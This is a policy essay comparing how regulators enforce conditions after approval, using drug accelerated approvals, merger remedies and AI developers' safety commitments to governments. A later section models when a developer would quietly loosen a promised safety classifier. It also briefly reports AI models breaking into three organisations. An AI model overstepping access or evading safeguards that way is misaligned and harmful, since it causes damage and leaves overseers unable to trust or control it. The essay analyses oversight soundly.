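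Fortune (2023) called this the first time the FDA had formally forced a drug with an early approval off the market, because earlier manufacturers had withdrawn their drugs once they knew an order was coming. In a similar case in 2011, the FDA revoked Avastin's approval for breast cancer after the company contested the decision for 11 months, but the drug stayed on sale for other cancers.

Contests like these are rare, and Kaltenboeck and colleagues count only three in the history of the pathway. But the length of the Makena case mattered for every other negotiation, because any company could see that refusing to withdraw a drug might bring two more years of sales.

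### The 2022 reform

Congress changed the law in December 2022, four months before the Makena decision. The immediate cause was Aduhelm, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in 2021 after the agency's advisers had voted against regular approval. Three advisers resigned. The manufacturer, Biogen, at first charged $56,000 a year. Medicare then restricted coverage for drugs of this type and made it conditional on the collection of further clinical evidence.

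The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act changed three of the steps:

- Before approval, the FDA must set the conditions for the confirmatory trial, and it may require the trial to be under way already.
- During the trial, the company must report its progress every 180 days instead of once a year.
- After a failure, the FDA can use a faster withdrawal procedure.

The USC Schaeffer Center (2025) notes that the first change gives the FDA a power it is not obliged to use. The FDA has said it will count a trial as under way if the trial has a realistic completion date, shows progress towards that date and has begun to enrol patients. The agency now also requires the label to explain that the drug's benefit is uncertain.

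Starting early deals with the enrolment problem, since patients join the trial before they can get the drug elsewhere. Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed 15 people from drug companies, insurers, patient groups and other organisations, and found that insurers and manufacturers mostly welcomed the requirement. Their agreement is notable because insurers want more evidence before they pay, while companies usually want to launch sooner.

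Small companies may not be able to afford a confirmatory trial before approval. In September 2025 the FDA granted accelerated approval to Forzinity, a treatment for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease with fewer than 150 living patients in the United States. Its manufacturer, Stealth BioTherapeutics, had laid off 30% of its staff after an earlier rejection. The company planned to pay for the confirmatory trial by selling a voucher that the FDA awards with some approvals, so it could not begin the trial until the drug was approved. It had until early 2026 to start enrolling patients.

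The best evidence that the reform works comes from Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug whose manufacturer contested withdrawal under the new procedure. The FDA completed the process in seven months, compared with 30 for Makena. One case cannot show how well the procedure would work for a larger company or a more popular drug.

Withdrawals have also become more common. The FDA withdrew six cancer approvals between 1999 and 2021, and it has withdrawn 25 since. Congress's action explains only part of the increase, because the agency's cancer centre had begun reviewing unresolved approvals in 2021, before Congress acted. In most cases the company gave up the approval when the FDA asked.

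It is too early to say whether trials now finish on time, since many of those that began under the new rules are not yet due. The FDA could help outsiders find out by publishing the progress reports that companies send it every 180 days. The agency's *Accelerated Approval Council Activities Report CY 2025*, an annual report that the reform requires, mentions that officials discussed these progress reports but gives no figures on how many companies were on schedule. It records 12 new accelerated approvals in 2025 up to early December.

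### Elevidys

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. The one-time treatment costs $3.2 million. Sarepta Therapeutics won accelerated approval for it in June 2023, for boys aged four and five who could still walk, according to Citeline's *Sarepta Obtains Broader DMD Label For Elevidys*.

The confirmatory trial, with more than 120 boys, missed its main goal that October. On a 34-point scale of movement, treated boys improved by 2.6 points and boys on placebo by 1.9, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Treated boys did improve on some secondary measures, such as how fast they could walk a short distance (Muscular Dystrophy News' *New FDA Elevidys label limits use to DMD patients who can walk*), and many parents regarded those gains as meaningful. In June 2024 the FDA gave the drug regular approval for patients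 aged four and over who could walk, and a new accelerated approval for those who no longer could.

Two boys in the second group then died of liver failure. On 15 June 2025 Sarepta stopped shipping Elevidys for patients who could not walk. A third patient, a 51-year-old man, died after receiving an experimental Sarepta therapy for a different form of muscular dystrophy. That therapy used the same type of virus as Elevidys to carry the gene into the body.

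On Friday 18 July the FDA used its powers to halt Sarepta's trials for that other disease and revoke a special designation for the company's technology. It also asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys voluntarily, and announced the same day that "the company refused to do so". Sarepta was already withholding the drug from patients who could not walk, so it was refusing only to stop shipments for those who could. It argued that its data showed no new safety problem for those patients (CGTLive, 2025).

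Sarepta gave way the following Monday and announced what it called a temporary pause in all shipments from the close of business on 22 July. According to BioSpace's *Lack of Transparency Tarnishes Sarepta's Sheen as Patient Deaths Trigger FDA Battle*, investors had reacted badly to the company's lack of openness about the deaths. On 28 July the FDA supported resuming shipments for patients who could walk, having concluded that the death of an eight-year-old in Brazil was unrelated to the drug. Fierce Pharma's *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys* called the decision hard to follow scientifically because the agency did not address the three deaths that had prompted the request.

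The FDA could not have used its new, faster withdrawal procedure to stop all shipments, because that procedure covers only accelerated approvals. The agency had already converted the approval for patients who could walk into a full one, despite the failed trial, so Sarepta no longer had to prove anything to keep selling to them. An informal request was quicker than the remaining formal routes, but Sarepta was free to refuse it, as OpenAI presumably was when officials asked for a limited release of GPT-5.6.

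Kaltenboeck and colleagues criticise the FDA for departing from its own procedures. A proposed withdrawal gives families, doctors and the company time to comment and prepare, whereas the July request caused several days that the patient group Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy described as unsettling. The complaint is fair, but a slow procedure is hard to defend if patients are dying from a treatment that cannot be reversed.

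The dispute ended in November 2025, when the FDA approved a new label that Sarepta had submitted. The label carries the agency's most prominent safety warning and no longer covers patients who cannot walk. Sarepta must also follow about 200 patients for at least a year to measure the risk of liver injury. By July 2026, Elevidys sales were falling and Sarepta had appointed a new chief executive (Fidler, 2026, *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*).

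Sarepta's earlier drugs are a better example of late proof having few consequences for a company. The FDA approved Exondys 51, also for Duchenne, in 2016. The drug is meant to restore a missing muscle protein, and key FDA staff thought patients would need at least 10% of the normal level to benefit. Trials showed less than 1%. Sarepta missed the deadline for its confirmatory trial and still sells the drug. In November 2025 it published results from trials of two similar medicines, in which treated patients had no statistically significant advantage over those on placebo in climbing stairs after 96 weeks. The company still plans to seek regular approval for both.

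### Annual renewal in Europe

The European Union has a similar pathway, called conditional marketing authorisation. Under Regulation 507/2006, an authorisation is valid for one year. To renew it, the company must apply and report on the required studies it has not yet completed. A committee of the European Medicines Agency reviews the evidence and advises the European Commission, which decides. An American accelerated approval has no expiry date, so it continues until the company gives it up or the FDA completes a withdrawal.

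This difference should matter most when a trial is late but nothing dramatic has happened. An American official who wants to act on the delay has to start a case, which brings work and conflict. In Europe, regulators review the approval every year, and the company has to explain the delay to keep the drug on the market.

An expiry date does not guarantee a quick end, however, because a company that applies for renewal on time keeps its authorisation until the Commission decides. Translarna, another Duchenne drug, received its conditional authorisation in 2014. The committee first recommended against renewing it in September 2023, after concluding that the company had not confirmed its benefit. The company asked for a re-examination, the Commission sent the question back for further review, and the authorisation ended only in March 2025. The 18 months between the first recommendation and the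 end of the authorisation were shorter than the delay in the Makena case but much longer than in the Pepaxto case.

### The case for selling first

The main argument for the pathway is that people also die waiting for drugs. The FDA used it to approve early HIV drugs and imatinib, which transformed the treatment of one form of leukaemia. Merck says the pathway brought its cancer drug Keytruda to patients about three years sooner. Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*, call the programme largely successful because the FDA had converted half of all accelerated approvals to full approval, in a median of 3.2 years. They work for Amgen, a large drug company, but their figures fit the independent studies, so the disagreement is about whether converting half is a good result.

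Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, tried to measure what patients gained. They identified 90 cancer uses that received accelerated approval from 2012 to 2020 and estimated how many Medicare patients took each drug before the FDA converted the approval to a regular one or withdrew it. They used survival data from the trials to model how much longer those patients lived than they would have on the standard treatment, and compared that gain with the extra cost.

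About 179,000 patients got early access and gained an estimated 76,000 years of life, an average of about five months each. Medicare spent $263,000 for each year of life gained. But three approvals, two for lung cancer and one for melanoma, accounted for 68% of the gain. Fewer than half of the patients took a drug that prolongs life, and 17% took one that later lost its approval for that use.

Medicare does not publish which cancer each patient took a drug for, so the researchers inferred this from a private insurer's claims. Their estimate also leaves out quality of life and patients outside Medicare, most of whom are under 65. Another study, which Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite, estimated that 911,000 cancer patients had gained 263,000 years of life by 2022. That total is much larger, but the average gain per patient is similar, at three to four months.

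These results support both sides. Without early access, patients would have lost tens of thousands of years of life, more than two-thirds of them among patients taking three drugs. But most patients with early access took a drug, often a toxic and expensive one, that did not help them live longer. A patient with months to live may reasonably take that chance if someone explains the odds.

The alternatives could also be worse. Some reformers would let companies sell drugs shown to be safe, without evidence that they work. Nearly everyone Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed feared that insurers would not have to cover such drugs, so only the rich could get them, and that companies would have little reason to run further trials. Regular approval can rest on the same kind of early evidence as accelerated approval, without the duty to confirm it. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization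 of accelerated approval in oncology* (2026) reports that most approvals for adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were regular approvals of additional uses, based on surrogates.

The interviewees also thought that a drug was more likely to succeed if it had a large effect on the surrogate, and less likely if the effect was small or if the company sought accelerated approval after the drug had failed to qualify for regular approval. Exondys 51 and Aduhelm each had one of these warning signs when the FDA approved them. If the interviewees are right, the FDA could avoid some of the long disputes over withdrawal by refusing the weakest applications, with little harm to the patients who have gained most from early access.

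## Merger remedies: conditions attached to approved deals

Companies that want to merge often get approval in exchange for obligations they must meet afterwards, much as drug makers do under accelerated approval. Competition authorities call these obligations remedies and use them mostly when a merger would harm customers in a few markets but be harmless, or even useful, elsewhere.

In the United States, the Justice Department and the FTC both review mergers, and either can ask a court to block one that may substantially lessen competition. *Antitrust on Aisle Five* (Dong, Koh and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agencies often settle instead because a trial takes up months of staff time, and if the judge refuses to block the merger, it goes ahead with no conditions. The companies usually propose the terms, including what they will sell and to whom, and the agency decides whether to accept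 them.

### Structural and conduct remedies

A structural remedy changes who owns some of the merging companies' assets. This is usually a divestiture, in which the companies sell a factory, a brand or some shops to a buyer who will compete with them. A conduct remedy leaves the merged company whole but restricts its behaviour. The company might have to keep supplying a rival, or promise not to punish customers who buy elsewhere.

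John Kwoka, an economist at Northeastern University, attributes the difference to incentives. After a divestiture, the new owner wants to take customers from the merged company and will try to do so without an official telling it to. After a conduct remedy, Kwoka (2016) writes in *Merger Remedies*, the market has one fewer decision-maker and the merged company has to act against its own interest. It will predictably look for ways around the rules, and the agency knows far less about the business than the company does.

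A sale is not always practical. Two merging airlines, for example, may overlap on only a few routes, and a single route is worth little to a buyer without the rest of the network. Kwoka accepts that conduct remedies have a better chance where the product is simple and standardised, the company keeps the relevant units apart, an outside monitor watches the company, and technology does not change too fast.

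American policy on remedies has changed repeatedly. In 2011 the Justice Department endorsed wider use of conduct remedies. Under President Biden, the heads of both agencies wanted to avoid remedies of either type. Kwoka's *Revisiting Structural Remedies* quotes the Justice Department's antitrust chief, Jonathan Kanter, as saying that remedies short of blocking a merger "too often miss the mark". The agencies have since resumed settling. *Back on track*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, counts ten US consent decrees in 2025, the most since 2021, and reports that American and EU authorities still clearly prefer divestitures.

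### Decrees, decisions and monitors

Remedies are binding in a way that most AI companies' promises to governments are not, though the legal form depends on the authority.

| | US Justice Department | US FTC | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Consent decree of a federal court | The FTC's own order | Terms attached to the decision clearing the merger |
| Outside scrutiny | 60 days of public comment, then a judge decides whether the decree is in the public interest | 30 days of public comment | Commission staff ask competitors and customers about the proposed terms |
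| Who checks | Department staff, sometimes with a monitor | FTC staff, often with a monitor | Usually a trustee whom the Commission approves |
| Penalty for a breach | Contempt of court | More than $50,000 per violation per day | Up to 10% of worldwide turnover, and possible loss of the clearance |

The company normally pays for the monitor or trustee, an outside professional who reports to the authority. This saves public money, but the authority still has to pay officials to read the reports, investigate complaints and, if necessary, go to court.

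EU law distinguishes conditions, which set the result that the Commission wants, from obligations, which are the steps toward it. Selling a factory is typically a condition, and appointing a trustee to oversee the sale is an obligation. If the companies breach a condition, the clearance no longer applies, but if they breach an obligation, the Commission may revoke it.

The Tunney Act of 1974 requires a judge to review Justice Department decrees. It also requires the company to disclose its contacts with government officials about the settlement, with some exceptions for its lawyers. The commitments that Anthropic made to the Commerce Department in June 2026 went through no comparable process.

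### The FTC's study of its own orders

The FTC has twice studied whether its merger remedies worked. Its 1999 study counted a divestiture as successful if the buyer was still operating in the market, and 75% passed. This was an easy test, because a buyer can stay in business without competing very hard.

The second study covered all 89 merger orders that the agency issued from 2006 to 2012. Staff followed them up in three ways:

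- For 50 orders, they interviewed buyers, competitors and customers, and collected sales figures.
- For 15 orders, on businesses such as supermarkets, pharmacies and clinics, they sent the buyers questionnaires.
- For 24 orders in the drug industry, they relied mainly on public information and what the agency already knew.

In the 50 case studies, a remedy counted as a success if competition stayed at its earlier level or returned to it within two or three years. By that standard, 69% succeeded. Another 14% were "qualified successes", where competition recovered more slowly.

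Every divestiture of an ongoing business succeeded, compared with about 70% of divestitures of selected assets in mergers that had not yet closed. A buyer of a whole business gets its staff, suppliers and customers, while a buyer of selected assets has to find or build whatever is missing. Some buyers had trouble with this but did not tell FTC staff or the monitor, so the agency could not help them.

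The FTC (2017) concluded that its process was generally effective. The study has been influential. For instance, the International Center for Law & Economics' *Merger Divestitures* cites its success rate of around 80% to argue that divestitures usually work. But FTC staff were judging their own agency's orders, and they relied heavily on what market participants told them. PYMNTS's *Methodology Matters* (2024) summarises an article that found weaknesses in the method serious enough to undercut the study's conclusions.

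### What happened to divested supermarkets

Dong and colleagues, several of them FTC economists, used harder data to study supermarkets. Since 1990 the FTC has ordered companies to sell more than 600 stores in over 25 mergers. The researchers found 448 of these stores in government employment records and compared each with ten similar stores owned by other chains in other local areas.

Within a year, the divested shops were 13 percentage points more likely to have closed than the comparison shops. Employment, counting both closures and job cuts, fell by about a third and was still far below its old level after five years. Dong, Koh and colleagues attribute about half of the employment loss to closures. In two mergers for which they had sales data, sales at the divested shops fell by 20% to 30%.

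They found two main causes. The merging companies tended to sell their weaker shops, which already had lower sales and profit margins than nearby shops the companies kept. The companies also tended to sell to weaker buyers. In one merger with several buyers, shops sold to small chains still had sales about a third lower ten years later, while those sold to larger chains increased their sales. Both choices suit the merging companies, since they will compete with whoever buys the shops. Remodelling costs and the disruption of changing owners mattered much less.

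The FTC does not seem to have got better at divestitures over time. Average employment losses over five years were 28% for the earlier ones and 35% for the later ones.

Jobs and sales are indirect measures of competition, and a smaller shop may still hold down a rival's prices. Supermarkets also depend on warehouses and own-brand products that a store's buyer does not get, so the results may not apply elsewhere. Studies of individual remedies in other industries have mostly been favourable, though Dong and colleagues cite one on generic drugs that found markets with divestitures had fewer competitors two to four years later.

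### Haggen

The best-known failure of a merger remedy involved Haggen, a supermarket chain in the Pacific Northwest. In January 2015 the FTC let Albertsons buy Safeway, a rival chain, on condition that the companies sell 168 shops. Haggen bought 146 of them, growing from 18 shops to 164 across five states. Many of the new shops were in places where shoppers had never heard of Haggen.

In September 2015 Haggen filed for bankruptcy. It had already sued Albertsons for more than $1 billion, alleging that Albertsons had misused confidential information and supplied misleading data to sabotage the new shops. Albertsons denied this, and the two sides later settled for a small fraction of the claim. In November Albertsons agreed to buy back 33 of the shops it had sold. By 2016, according to the International Center for Law & Economics, Haggen had also sold Albertsons its 29 remaining shops.

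The merging companies had complied with the order by selling the shops to a buyer the FTC had approved, but the order could not oblige Haggen to run them well. By the time Haggen failed, Albertsons and Safeway had been one company for months, and the FTC had no realistic way to restore the old competition.

The case affected the next large grocery merger. Kroger offered to sell 413 shops, and later 579, to the wholesaler C&S so that it could buy Albertsons. The FTC rejected the offer and sued to block the merger, arguing partly that C&S had little experience running supermarkets. A federal judge blocked the merger in December 2024.

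### Dish and the fourth mobile network

T-Mobile's purchase of Sprint was going to cut the number of national mobile networks in the United States from four to three. In July 2019 the Justice Department accepted a plan to create a new fourth network. The satellite television company Dish, which owned a lot of unused spectrum (licences to transmit on particular radio frequencies) but had no mobile network, would buy Sprint's prepaid business, including the Boost brand, for $1.4 billion. T-Mobile would let Dish's customers use its network for seven years while Dish built its own, and would offer Dish at least 20,000 cell sites.

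The remedy was structural in form, but Dish would depend for years on the company it was supposed to challenge. This soon became a problem when T-Mobile planned to switch off an old Sprint network that millions of Boost customers still used. Dish complained that the shutdown was too early. In July 2021 the Justice Department told both companies that it had "grave concerns", and T-Mobile then postponed the shutdown by three months.

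Dish had also promised the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates spectrum, that its 5G network would cover 70% of the population by June 2023, and agreed to pay up to $2.2 billion if it fell short. It reported meeting the target on time. But the number of Boost customers fell from about 9 million in 2020 to about 7 million at the end of 2024.

In 2025 the FCC opened a review of whether Dish's parent company, EchoStar, was using its spectrum properly. That August, when the Justice Department's decree still had more than a year to run, EchoStar agreed to sell some of the spectrum to AT&T for about $23 billion. In September it agreed to sell more to SpaceX for about $17 billion. Boost would keep selling phone plans but would rely mainly on AT&T's network.

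Dish met the coverage condition, which was the easiest to check. Its coverage showed that the equipment was in place, but the remedy was meant to create a company that could take customers from the other three, and nobody had set a target or penalty for that. The UK's competition authority accepted a comparable promise of network investment when it cleared the merger of Vodafone and Three in 2024. A&O Shearman reports that the European Commission doubts such commitments can work.

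### Kwoka's price figures and the objections

Kwoka has tried to measure how remedies affect prices. He collected about 50 published studies of completed mergers. Most of the studies compared the prices of the merged company's products with those of similar products elsewhere. Together they provided about 120 estimates.

| Mergers | Average price change |
|---|---|
| All | +7.2% |
| With a divestiture | +7.1% |
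| With a conduct remedy | +16.0% |

A fully effective remedy should prevent any price rise, so Kwoka concluded that neither type had worked well and that conduct remedies had done much worse.

Vita and Osinski, in *John Kwoka's Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*, strongly disputed this. Both were economists at the FTC, one of the agencies Kwoka had criticised. Vita (2018), in *Kwoka’s Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*, continues the argument after Kwoka replied, and makes four main objections:

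- The sample is tiny. Only six of the mergers had divestitures and four had conduct remedies, and Kwoka has conceded that three of these ten did not belong there. Removing one of them lowered the average for divestitures from 7.0% to 5.6%.
- Kwoka gave no standard errors, which measure how much an average might vary by chance, so the price rises could be noise.
- He gave precise and imprecise estimates the same weight.
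- Some of the mergers date from the 1970s, and other agencies had reviewed several of them.

According to Vita, Kwoka answered that the usual weighting method is not feasible for studies of this kind and that it is fair to analyze old cases. Vita points to several economics papers that use the method. Kwoka acknowledged that some of his findings rest on few observations.

That objection is the most damaging, because four mergers or fewer cannot support a figure of 16%, or even show reliably that conduct remedies do worse than divestitures. Selection is also a problem. Agencies attach remedies to the mergers that worry them most, and prices might have risen further without the remedies. Simons (2020), then the FTC's chairman, called the work an important contribution but said it had limits.

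European results look better. In *An Assessment of European Mergers*, Mariuzzo, Ormosi and Havell of the University of East Anglia applied Kwoka's method to 27 mergers. They found that prices rose by an average of 0.6% after mergers with remedies and 5.1% after mergers cleared without any, and concluded that remedies in their sample prevented price rises. These averages do not separate divestitures from conduct remedies, so they do not contradict Kwoka's view of conduct remedies. His argument from incentives does not depend on the disputed averages, and the best test of it is the longest-running American conduct remedy of recent years.

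### Live Nation and Ticketmaster

In January 2010 the Justice Department allowed Live Nation, the largest American concert promoter, to merge with Ticketmaster, the largest ticket seller. Under the decree's structural terms, Ticketmaster had to sell one ticketing business, Paciolan, and license its own software to AEG, a rival promoter. AEG eventually set up its own ticketing service with another supplier. The main protection for venues was a conduct term that barred Live Nation for ten years from withholding concerts from a venue because the venue used a different ticket seller.

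This rule is hard to enforce. A promoter has many legitimate reasons to send a tour to one arena instead of another, so a venue that loses concerts can rarely prove retaliation. A venue that depends on Live Nation's tours also takes a risk by complaining.

In December 2019, seven months before the decree was due to expire, the Justice Department said that Live Nation had repeatedly broken it by threatening venues and retaliating against them. Live Nation denied this but agreed to tougher terms, which the court approved in January 2020. The new terms extended the decree by five and a half years, until the end of 2025, added an independent monitor and an internal compliance officer, and reduced the evidence the department needed to prove a breach. They also set a penalty of $1 million for each violation, which was less than Live Nation's average hourly revenue in 2019, when it took in about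 $11.5 billion.

Despite the tougher decree, the department and dozens of states sued Live Nation in May 2024. The department argued that the merger it had cleared in 2010 had created an illegal monopoly, according to Axios' *Live Nation and Ticketmaster lose antitrust case* (2026). It wanted a court to separate the two companies. At the trial, the states' lawyer said Ticketmaster had 86% of the market for concerts, and 73% with sports included, according to WHYY's *Jury finds that Ticketmaster and Live Nation had an anticompetitive monopoly*.

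The trial began in March 2026, and a week later the Justice Department settled. Houghton (2026), in *Live Nation Legal Tracker*, lists the terms:

- Live Nation keeps Ticketmaster, and the ban on retaliation continues for another eight years.
- Live Nation sells 13 venues and ends its ticketing agreement with Oak View Group, a venue company.
- Ticketmaster's service fees at Live Nation's own amphitheatres are capped at 15%.
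- Outside promoters at those amphitheatres can sell up to half of their tickets through rival platforms.
- New exclusive ticketing contracts last no more than four years.
- Live Nation pays $280 million into a fund for the states' claims.

Thirty-three states and the District of Columbia refused to settle and carried on with the trial. On 15 April the jury found for them on every core federal antitrust claim. It decided that Ticketmaster had illegally monopolised ticketing for major concert venues, and that fans had paid an average of $1.72 too much per ticket. The law triples that overcharge when damages are calculated.

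Some of the new conduct terms are much easier to check than the old ones, since anyone can calculate whether a fee exceeds 15% or a contract runs longer than four years. But rivals say these terms would change little. AEG and the promoter Louis Messina asked the judge to reject the settlement, as ArtistDirect's *AEG and Promoter Louis Messina Urge Judge to Reject DOJ Settlement* (2026) reports. AEG estimates that Ticketmaster would keep control of about 6,500 of the 7,500 events held each year at major venues, and that rivals would gain access to only about 170 more. It also objects that competitors would have to connect to Ticketmaster's own system, the sort of dependence that hampered Dish. SeatGeek, another ticket seller, told the court that venues had feared losing Live Nation's shows if they switched, and that it had offered them "retaliation insurance". AEG and SeatGeek would both gain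 from a tougher remedy, but SeatGeek's evidence concerns the kind of retaliation the 2010 decree was meant to prevent.

The Justice Department replies that its settlement helps artists and venues much sooner than any remedy the states could win, according to Law360's *DOJ Defends Live Nation Deal As Boosting Competition Sooner*. The department has a point about timing, since appeals could delay a court-ordered sale for years. But the settlement again relies on a ban that the department accused Live Nation of repeatedly breaking.

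Judge Arun Subramanian had not ruled on the settlement by late November 2026. The Tunney Act review has at least brought out facts that would have stayed hidden under a private agreement. On 22 October Live Nation disclosed contacts with the White House that it had not reported before, including a February call between President Trump and its chief executive, Michael Rapino. Hindustan Times' *The Trump Intervention That Got the DOJ Off Live Nation’s Back* (2026) had reported in August that two White House meetings preceded the deal.

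### Undoing a closed merger

The states want the judge to order Live Nation to sell Ticketmaster, and a trial on remedies could begin in February 2027, seventeen years after the merger. Live Nation plans to appeal, so Houghton expects any breakup order to remain under review into 2028.

Authorities have the legal power to reverse a merger. American agencies can sue over a merger long after it closes, and the European Commission can order companies to dissolve one that breaches a condition of its clearance. But attempts to reverse a merger rarely succeed, because the companies combine their staff, contracts and computer systems soon after closing, and there may no longer be a separate business to sell. Kwoka and Valletti observe in *Confronting Consummated Mergers* (2025) that divestiture often seems impractical by that stage and conduct remedies are of doubtful value, so many harmful mergers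 remain in place. Ticketmaster would be easier to separate than most, because it still has its own brand and sells a distinct service.

Expiry dates make this worse. The ban on retaliation was to last ten years, but the merger was permanent. Whenever the ban was due to expire, the department had to prove misconduct or negotiate again to keep it in force, while Live Nation only had to wait. Divestitures do not expire, but Haggen was a serious competitor for less than a year, and Dish's plan for an independent network lasted about six years.

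Kwoka and Waller, in *Fix It or Forget It*, propose instead that agencies refuse all conduct remedies and consider only structural changes that the companies have made, or at least committed to, before asking for clearance. An agency could then still block the merger if the fix looked weak, but it would also have to block, or fight in court, some mergers that a well-designed remedy could have made harmless.

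## Which conditions keep their force after launch

Dish would have owed up to $2.2 billion if it had missed its network coverage target, which it met on time. Live Nation was under a federal court order not to retaliate against venues, and the Justice Department accused it of doing so repeatedly. Both companies were legally bound, so that alone does not explain why Dish complied and Live Nation apparently did not. The comparison below covers the main cases and two kinds of American security agreement in which a company's promise to the government is legally binding.

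| Case | What the company owed | Legal form | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Detect risks, report malicious activity, work on protocols for future models | Commitments named in a Commerce Department letter | Federal officials | Commerce may bring back the licence requirement |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | A short delay, approved users and access for testing, all before general release | Informal request | CAISI and White House offices | No known sanction |
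| US review since August 2026 | Early access for up to 30 days | Voluntary, unpublished framework | The NSA and other agencies | No reported sanction |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Notices, opt-outs, age checks, a media campaign | Order under the GDPR | The Garante | A fine or a new restriction |
| Meta AI in Ireland | Objection form, data filtering, a report on safeguards | Regulator's recommendations and a reporting requirement | The DPC, largely from Meta's documents | An inquiry or court action |
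| X's Grok | Delete twelve weeks of posts and not train on them | Undertaking to the High Court | The DPC | Contempt of court |
| White House and Seoul pledges | Testing, public reports, safety frameworks | Voluntary pledge | Outside researchers and journalists | Bad publicity, or a deception case |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Statute | The state attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
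| Accelerated drug approval | Complete a confirmatory trial | Condition of approval, backed by statute | The FDA | Withdrawal of the approval |
| Live Nation | Not retaliate against venues | Consent decree | The Justice Department, with a monitor from 2020 | Contempt; from 2020, also $1 million per violation |
| Telecoms security agreements | Limit foreign employees' access, among other things | Condition of a licence | The Justice Department and the FCC | A fine or loss of the licence |
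| Foreign investment agreements | Protect data, sell assets, appoint security staff | Agreement enforceable under statute | The Treasury and other agencies | A fine, a new review or a court order |

### The basic calculation

Most of the sanctions in the last column are things a regulator may do, and a company deciding whether to keep a costly promise has to guess whether it will. Economists treat this as a comparison of costs. A company keeps a continuing condition when

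C < p × q × L

where C is the cost of complying, p is the chance that someone notices a breach, q is the chance that the regulator then acts, and L is what the company loses if it does.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has promised officials to keep a strict safety classifier on a hosted model. The classifier also blocks harmless work, which costs the developer $20 million a year in lost sales. If the developer quietly loosened it, officials would have a 50% chance of noticing. If they noticed, there would be a 40% chance that they ordered the model off the market, which would cost the developer $300 million. The expected loss from a breach is 0.5 × 0.4 × $300 million, or $60 million, so the developer keeps the classifier.

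In this scenario, officials become less willing to act and nothing else changes. The last column covers a hypothetical group of many developers with the same p and L, whose compliance costs are spread evenly between zero and $60 million.

| q | Expected loss from a breach | Does the $20 million developer comply? | Share of all developers that comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | $60 million | Yes | 100% |
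| 0.2 | $30 million | Yes | 50% |
| 0.1 | $15 million | No | 25% |
| 0.05 | $7.5 million | No | About 13% |

This developer stops complying once q falls below about 0.13, even though the written terms have not changed and the maximum penalty is still $300 million.

The calculation leaves out goodwill, staff convictions and the wish to stay on good terms with officials, all of which probably matter a lot in a small industry. It also assumes that companies break promises on purpose, but some breaches are accidents. Anthropic's models, for example, broke into three organisations because of a misunderstanding about internet access. For such accidents, C is the cost of the checks that would have prevented them, and a company that expects no consequences will tend to spend less on checks.

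### What moves each term

Customers start to build their work around a product soon after launch, so withdrawing it then harms them as well as the company. This lowers q. The makers of the drug Makena kept it on sale for four years after its confirmatory trial failed, partly because doctors had nothing else to offer. Axios reported that the loss of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, only three days after their launch, caused uncertainty across the industry and weakened the cyber defences of allies abroad. Commerce would face the same complaints from more customers if it brought the licence requirement back.

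A doubtful legal basis also lowers q, though perhaps by less than expected. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order against Anthropic had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Officials who do not have to consult other agencies can act quickly, and even an order that a judge eventually strikes down does weeks of damage first. Legal doubt therefore protects a company better against a long sanction than against a short one.

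Commerce can also bring back Anthropic's licence requirement when the company has breached nothing. This discretion frightens companies, but it also gives them less reason to keep any particular promise. If the chance of this happening is r, a breach adds only (1 − r) × p × q × L to the company's expected loss. If r is one half, the $60 million in the example becomes $30 million. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) describes broad executive discretion as the Trump administration's preferred way of governing, which suggests that r may not be small.

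Secret terms make a breach less likely to be noticed, because only people who know the terms can recognize one. Fable 5's users, for example, cannot tell whether September's looser cybersecurity safeguards are consistent with what Anthropic promised the Commerce Department. Customers, competitors and researchers can therefore give the government little help, and it has to detect breaches itself.

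L is large for a hosted model, at least for a while, because its maker can switch it off almost at once. The timing of the June order also mattered, because by the end of that month both Anthropic and OpenAI had confidentially filed to go public, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. A company in that position has more to lose from a sudden shutdown.

C tends to rise after launch. A drug trial gets harder to fill once patients can buy the drug, and a strict classifier loses a company more customers once a competitor offers a similar model with a looser one. Anthropic asked in June for rules "applied equally across frontier model developers". Equal rules would lower C for every company, since customers could not escape the restriction by switching, but would not lower it to zero. Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a nonprofit, told Reuters there was still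 a "question mark" over how Washington would treat equally dangerous Chinese models with fewer safeguards.

### How AI differs from drugs and mergers

The FDA takes months or years to withdraw a drug against its maker's wishes, and authorities rarely manage to undo a merger, but Anthropic took two models offline in an evening. Threatening to withdraw a hosted model is therefore much more practical than threatening to withdraw a drug or undo a merger, and officials can reverse a mistaken withdrawal within weeks.

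Conditions on AI models lose their force because the models are replaced so quickly. A model may be out of date before anyone has checked whether its maker kept the terms, and as customers move to newer models, the threat to withdraw an older one matters less. Drugs stay on sale for decades and mergers are usually permanent, so regulators in those fields worry that a condition will end too early, as the ban on retaliation by Live Nation nearly did.

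Lutnick seems to have noticed this during the June talks. The commitment in his letter of 26 June covered only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but the equivalent commitment four days later also covered future models. This change was probably a more valuable concession than the new classifier, though it received much less attention. However, the sanction did not clearly extend to future models. The licence requirement that Lutnick could reimpose had applied to two named models, and Commerce would probably have to send a new letter, with new reasons, to restrict their successors.

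Safeguards are also unusually easy to change. An American drug maker needs the FDA's consent before it makes a major change to an approved product, while Anthropic can retrain a classifier or move its threshold on its own servers. Most such changes are improvements, and a rule against them would leave models exposed to newly found jailbreaks. However, an outsider sees only whether a request goes through and may not know why.

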